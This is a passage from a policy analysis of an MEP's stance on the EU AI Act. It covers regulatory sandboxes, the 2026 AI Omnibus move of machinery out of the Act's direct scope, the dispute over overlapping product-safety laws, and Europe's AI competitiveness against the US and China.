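The startup pays no fine for breaching the AI Act in the sandbox if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Hahn had proposed a similar protection in amendment 2881. But the startup remains liable for damage to others under Article 57, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, so an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects during a test could still sue. Hahn did not try to change this liability, and it seems right, since the applicant gains nothing from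 the experiment.

### What Hahn wanted from sandboxes, and what she got

Hahn has repeatedly praised sandboxes. In a Renew Europe release in May 2023, she called stronger experimentation in them a priority, so that the EU could become a "hotspot for research and innovation". In a Renew Europe statement in March 2024, she counted them among the successes of the final Act, though she also wished for a more innovation-friendly law.

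Her sandbox amendments give some idea of what a friendlier law would have contained, though she did not specify this herself. Amendment 2334 would have let startups fulfil their conformity assessment duties inside the sandbox at "significantly reduced costs". It also required enough staff and money to prevent backlogs. Amendment 3312 would have added an annex setting out an EU-wide programme with a single online portal, help with technical standards and contacts to investors. The Commission would have expanded the programme in phases while measuring its cost-effectiveness.

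The final Act instead required every member state to set up at least one sandbox, alone or with others, by August 2026. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties start for Annex III systems. If the startup applied that day and the authority took its full three months, the startup would get an answer in early November and have about a month left for testing. Firms in countries that set up sandboxes sooner have an advantage. Spain, for example, admitted twelve high-risk systems to a pilot in 2025.

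The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to open an EU-level sandbox. SMEs and small mid-caps would have priority, but the sandbox is open only to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A startup that builds on another company's model does not normally qualify. The EU-level sandbox does little for the firms that Hahn said in December 2023 she wanted to help, and it is much narrower than the programme she proposed in 2022.

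### Do sandboxes help firms?

The best evidence comes from finance. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli and three other economists studied the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Firms entered in stages, so the economists could compare those already inside with those still to enter. After entry, firms raised about 15 percent more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half.

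The result supports Hahn's view that supervised testing can help young companies. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and investors may have treated admission as a sign of quality. In that case, a sandbox open to everyone would help less. And the economists measured funding, which does not show whether the products were safer or cheaper to bring into compliance.

AI firms could benefit less from the AI Act sandbox than financial firms did from the British one. A financial firm normally needs a licence before it can serve customers, and the British regulator could grant a restricted licence for the test or relax some of its own rules. An AI startup needs no licence, and the AI Act sandbox gives it advice and protection from fines but no exemption from the high-risk requirements.

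Research on European sandboxes is mostly about their design. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites work by the OECD and the World Bank on better dialogue between regulators and new firms. It also cites the World Bank's warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, sees similar difficulties for member states and groups them under capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers.

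Attractiveness may be the hardest of these to achieve. A startup must spend scarce staff time on the sandbox and show an unfinished product to officials who may later inspect it, and it still pays for its own conformity assessment. The Commission reported in a 2025 written answer that its innovation hubs had delivered over 20,000 services to SMEs, but that count does not show whether any firm reached the market sooner or spent less. The cost-effectiveness review in Hahn's amendment 3312 could have helped to show this.

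## Overlapping product laws, legal certainty and competition with the US and China

Hahn's objection to double regulation concerns manufacturers such as robot makers, which were already subject to product-safety law and now had to comply with the AI Act as well. A startup selling recruitment software, by contrast, had no product-safety law to comply with before the Act. In 2026, double regulation became the most disputed point in the AI Omnibus talks.

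### An industrial robot under two laws

One example is a robot arm that welds car parts next to human workers. Its camera system stops the arm when someone steps too close and uses machine learning to keep adapting after installation.

The robot must comply with the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its maker must identify the hazards, reduce them by design, document the work, write instructions and attach the CE mark. Because the camera system protects people and changes its own behaviour, an outside body must check it before sale.

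That outside check also made the system high-risk under the original AI Act. The maker would have had to meet the Act's requirements on training data, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale, most of which were new to machinery law. But the Act also required risk management, technical documentation and cybersecurity, which the Machinery Regulation already covered.

The AI Act allowed the maker to use the machinery procedure for both laws and combine tests and documents, so it did not require a second inspection. ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, an analysis by the German electrical and digital industry association, argues that this brings little relief in practice. The maker still has to satisfy both laws where they cover the same point, too few inspection bodies are approved under the AI Act, and without harmonised standards many firms cannot certify their own products.

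The legislators were inconsistent about whether the AI Act overlaps with the product laws. In recital 37 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, they wrote that the Act complements those laws without duplicating them, but in recital 42 they conceded that it might overlap with the Machinery Regulation.

### The case for moving every product law

The Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that toys, lifts, medical devices and machines would be treated like cars. The Commission would have had to write AI requirements into each product law.

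Hahn and Voss defended this "merger" in Table.Media on 22 April 2026. They argued that layers of regulation were weakening Europe in international competition, and that the merger was a response to this rather than an attack on consumer or worker protection. Since at least 2022, Hahn had objected to regulating the same matter twice.

ZVEI, whose members would benefit from the change, makes the case in more detail. It argues that the requirements would stay the same but sit in a different law. It also points to conflicts between the AI Act and medical device law, which define a significant change to a product differently. The AI Act aims to minimise risk, while medical device law weighs risk against benefit to the patient. These conflicts matter more than duplicate paperwork, which a firm can combine, because it cannot comply with contradictory requirements.

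More than thirty organisations opposed the merger in an *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They included consumer groups, doctors, hospitals and the TÜV association, whose members earn money from product checks. The signatories warned that legislators would have to amend about twelve laws to restore the AI requirements, and that the requirements would diverge from one law to another. They added that official guidance already acknowledges that medical device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

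Whether the merger would have simplified compliance depends on the firm. A company that makes only robots would have had one main law to follow. A small supplier that sells the same camera system to makers of robots, lifts and medical devices might have had to follow three versions of the AI requirements instead of the single version in the AI Act. Hahn's argument fits the robot maker better than the supplier, although she wants to help small firms in general.

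### The November 2025 letter on privacy

On 12 November 2025, five months before the article with Voss, Hahn and four other Renew members signed a letter warning the Commission not to go too far in simplifying EU digital law. The Commission published its plans a week later. Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* that the members had asked the Commission to withdraw changes that would weaken privacy and fundamental rights. Their main concern was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to which a leaked draft would have added exemptions for tracking people without their consent. They also urged the Commission not to weaken control of the riskiest AI systems.

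The published proposal no longer changed the GDPR's definition of sensitive data. In *Digital Omnibus* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2025), Renew credited its own letter for this, but Social Democrats, Greens and Left members had also protested. In the same release, Hahn welcomed the simplification and asked for clarity on how the AI Act interacts with other laws, while defending citizens' rights.

The merger is compatible with the letter only if the product laws take over all the AI requirements. Otherwise, control of risky AI weakens, which the letter opposed. Michael McNamara, the Renew rapporteur, was less confident than Hahn and warned that the move into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying" (The Next Web, 2026).

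### From the March vote to the May deal

The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April that the governments had refused to follow the Parliament and had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, even though German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised relief for industry.

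Talks on 28 April ended without a deal after about twelve hours, as Reuters reported in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Both sides had already agreed to postpone the high-risk duties. According to Conventus Law, they failed to agree on how to assess AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The failure put the postponement at risk. Without a deal, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, before the necessary standards were ready. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens in Hahn's committee, blamed the EPP. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, she accused it of risking a "total legal vacuum" to benefit a few German companies. Her colleague Markéta Gregorová also blamed "part of Renew".

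Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* named seven countries that opposed the full move: Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary. Germany proposed moving industrial products and leaving the rest in Section A. The 7 May deal moved only machinery, which was close to the German proposal.

Hahn called the deal "a step into the right direction". According to Rolland-Calligaro, she said it cut red tape and strengthened legal certainty, and that an extension to more sectors was "unfortunately not possible with the member states". Her account of who blocked the extension is fair, because the Parliament had already voted for it.

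Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council then approved it as well.

### What the adopted law changes

| Product | Original AI Act, 2024 | Parliament's position, March 2026 | AI Omnibus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | AI Act and machinery law | Machinery law, with AI requirements to be added | Machinery law, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
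| Medical device | AI Act and device law | Device law, with AI requirements to be added | Both, but the Commission can switch off duplicate duties |
| Car | Vehicle law | No change | No change |

For the robot, the Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. This is stricter than for aviation, where the Commission need only take the AI Act's requirements into account. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the robot maker can use AI Act standards to show that it complies.

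The other eleven laws stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that duplicate duties can be limited. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on combining the procedures. A medical device maker could still get much of the relief Hahn wanted, depending on how the Commission uses these powers.

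The narrower definition of a safety component affects every product. The old definition left "safety function" undefined, but legislators have now limited it to functions intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The robot's camera system clearly has a safety function, while software that only schedules the robot's maintenance does not.

The rule on dangerous failures is unchanged, however. Software that makes the arm move faster has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if an error could make the arm hit a worker.

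### Dates, standards and one rulebook

For a manufacturer, legal certainty means knowing which law applies and when its duties start, and having technical standards that explain how to meet them. Of these three needs, the Omnibus best addresses when the duties start.

The Commission had wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Firms would not have known their deadline until the Commission decided. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that Parliament and Council both made those latest dates the fixed start dates instead. This gave firms at least as much time as the Commission's plan and let them schedule their work.

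However, the certainty came only on 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force six days before the old deadline for Annex III systems. By holding out for the merger in April, the Parliament prolonged the uncertainty Hahn wanted to end.

Companies that sell a product early also gain certainty. A lift maker that lawfully sells one unit of a lift model with a high-risk AI system before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the AI system's design. This protects the maker's investment, but passengers could be using older designs for years.

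Standards remain the weak point. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that work on them was progressing slowly. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with the product laws, but the duties will start on the fixed dates even if the standards are late again.

The robot maker also has more than one set of rules to follow. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, can apply to the robot. If the robot has a wireless connection, the Radio Equipment Directive, which stayed in Section A, can apply too.

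### Critics of the machinery exemption

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI-supported emergency braking fails to recognise the driver's colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, they argue that machinery lacks AI-specific protection until the Commission writes new rules, and that standards cannot create duties that are missing from the law.

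The gap is real but smaller than they suggest. The AI Act's duties for the products still in Section A will not apply until August 2028 either, so if the Commission meets its deadline, forklifts will get their AI requirements no later than lifts or toys. The Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving control systems to record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Those records would help investigate some accidents like this one, although they do not ensure that the training data were good.

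Their concern about what the Commission will write is harder to answer. The law requires "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, so each requirement is open to dispute. If the Commission is late, machinery will have no equivalent of the duties that apply to other products. Hahn's assurance that the merger would not reduce protection depends on work the Commission has not finished.

The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus does too little. She calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. This is largely true of Annex III software, whose providers got sixteen more months to meet almost the same duties. It is less true of machinery, which the Omnibus placed under a different legal regime.

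Industry groups welcomed the machinery exemption but wanted it extended to other products. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from the technology industry's European lobby, put the saving for a typical SME at up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE also regretted that medical devices were left out, since the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move them. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, asked for the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment.

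The €600,000 is probably far too high for the robot maker. DIGITALEUROPE based it on a 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. ZVEI, which also supports the merger, cites Commission estimates of €23,850 to €40,400 per product for a firm that can build on its existing management systems, as most machine makers can. The maker would save only the part of this cost that comes from doing the same work twice, because much of the work will return through the Machinery Regulation.

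### Hahn on foreign competition

Hahn argues that simpler rules would also help Europe compete. In her foreword to *Designing Europe's Future* (2025), edited by Cappelletti, Schulz and Borgne, she warned that Europe could not stand still "while others race ahead". She called for less red tape, a real single market for digital innovation, better access to capital and efforts to attract talent. She did not name the rivals, but Maartje Schulz writes in the introduction that Europe lags far behind the US and China. Hahn leads the ALDE Party, whose political foundation published the book.

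In 2022, Hahn was concerned that authoritarian states might set technical standards. This is a reason for the EU to finish its own quickly, since other countries cannot adopt them until they exist. In March 2024, she told Renew Europe that sharing a definition of AI with the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the US but not China, "ensures international compatibility". A shared definition can save an exporter from classifying its product twice, but the duties that follow still differ between countries.

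### Regulation, money and the single market

The high-risk duties cannot explain much of Europe's lag, because they do not apply yet. Firms may have held back investment in anticipation, but the US led in AI before the Act existed.

Capital is a more obvious cause. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the US and $9 billion in China. DIGITALEUROPE, citing the same index, puts Europe's share of the world total at under 10 percent. One chapter of the liberal study puts Europe at under 7 percent of private investment and under 5 percent of computing power for the most advanced models. These figures are for 2024, but the chapter's footnote cites a 2021 paper for them, so they are weak evidence, though the general picture is not in dispute.

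Energy adds to the cost of computing. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that energy-intensive firms in the EU paid about twice as much for electricity as those in the US. Hahn mentioned neither energy nor computing power in her foreword, and removing robots from the AI Act does not address either.

Europe does better on research. EFI (2026), an expert commission that advises the German government, found that the EU was level with the US in scientific publications on AI. DGAP's *Deutschlands Chance auf Tech-Leadership* (2025), a memo from a German foreign policy institute, argued that US immigration policy and doubts about research funding gave Europe a chance to attract talent. Europe seems to have more difficulty turning research into large companies, which supports Hahn's call for capital and a single market.

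Market fragmentation is the obstacle most closely related to regulation. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, from the British think tank BISI, reports that, according to the European Investment Bank, 62 percent of EU firms see regulatory fragmentation and compliance friction as major barriers. That figure covers all regulation, including differences between national laws. The AI Act was meant to prevent such differences by setting one law for 27 countries, so fragmentation is partly an argument for the Act.

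Direct evidence that AI rules drive business away is mostly anecdotal. In his *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), German digital minister Karsten Wildberger described a Munich founder whose AI made production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was American because the US legal framework was faster and simpler to apply. But software that only improves efficiency would not normally be high-risk under the AI Act.

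Siemens chief Roland Busch threatened to direct most of a planned €1 billion in AI investment to the US and China unless the Act changed, according to junge Welt's *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*. The threat is more relevant to Hahn's case because Siemens sells industrial technology and can choose where to invest. But it was a bargaining position, made while the law was under negotiation, and does not show where Siemens invested the money.

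Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued the opposite in October 2026. As Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, she said that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. This is plausible for a hospital buying diagnostic software, but she offered no more quantitative evidence than Hahn does.

Regulation probably matters most in industrial AI, where Europe already has strong manufacturers and a delay in certification can postpone a sale. It matters much less to Europe's gap in advanced general-purpose models. In a May 2026 debate, Renew and three other groups called for a European strategy on models such as Anthropic's Mythos, with investment as the remedy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.
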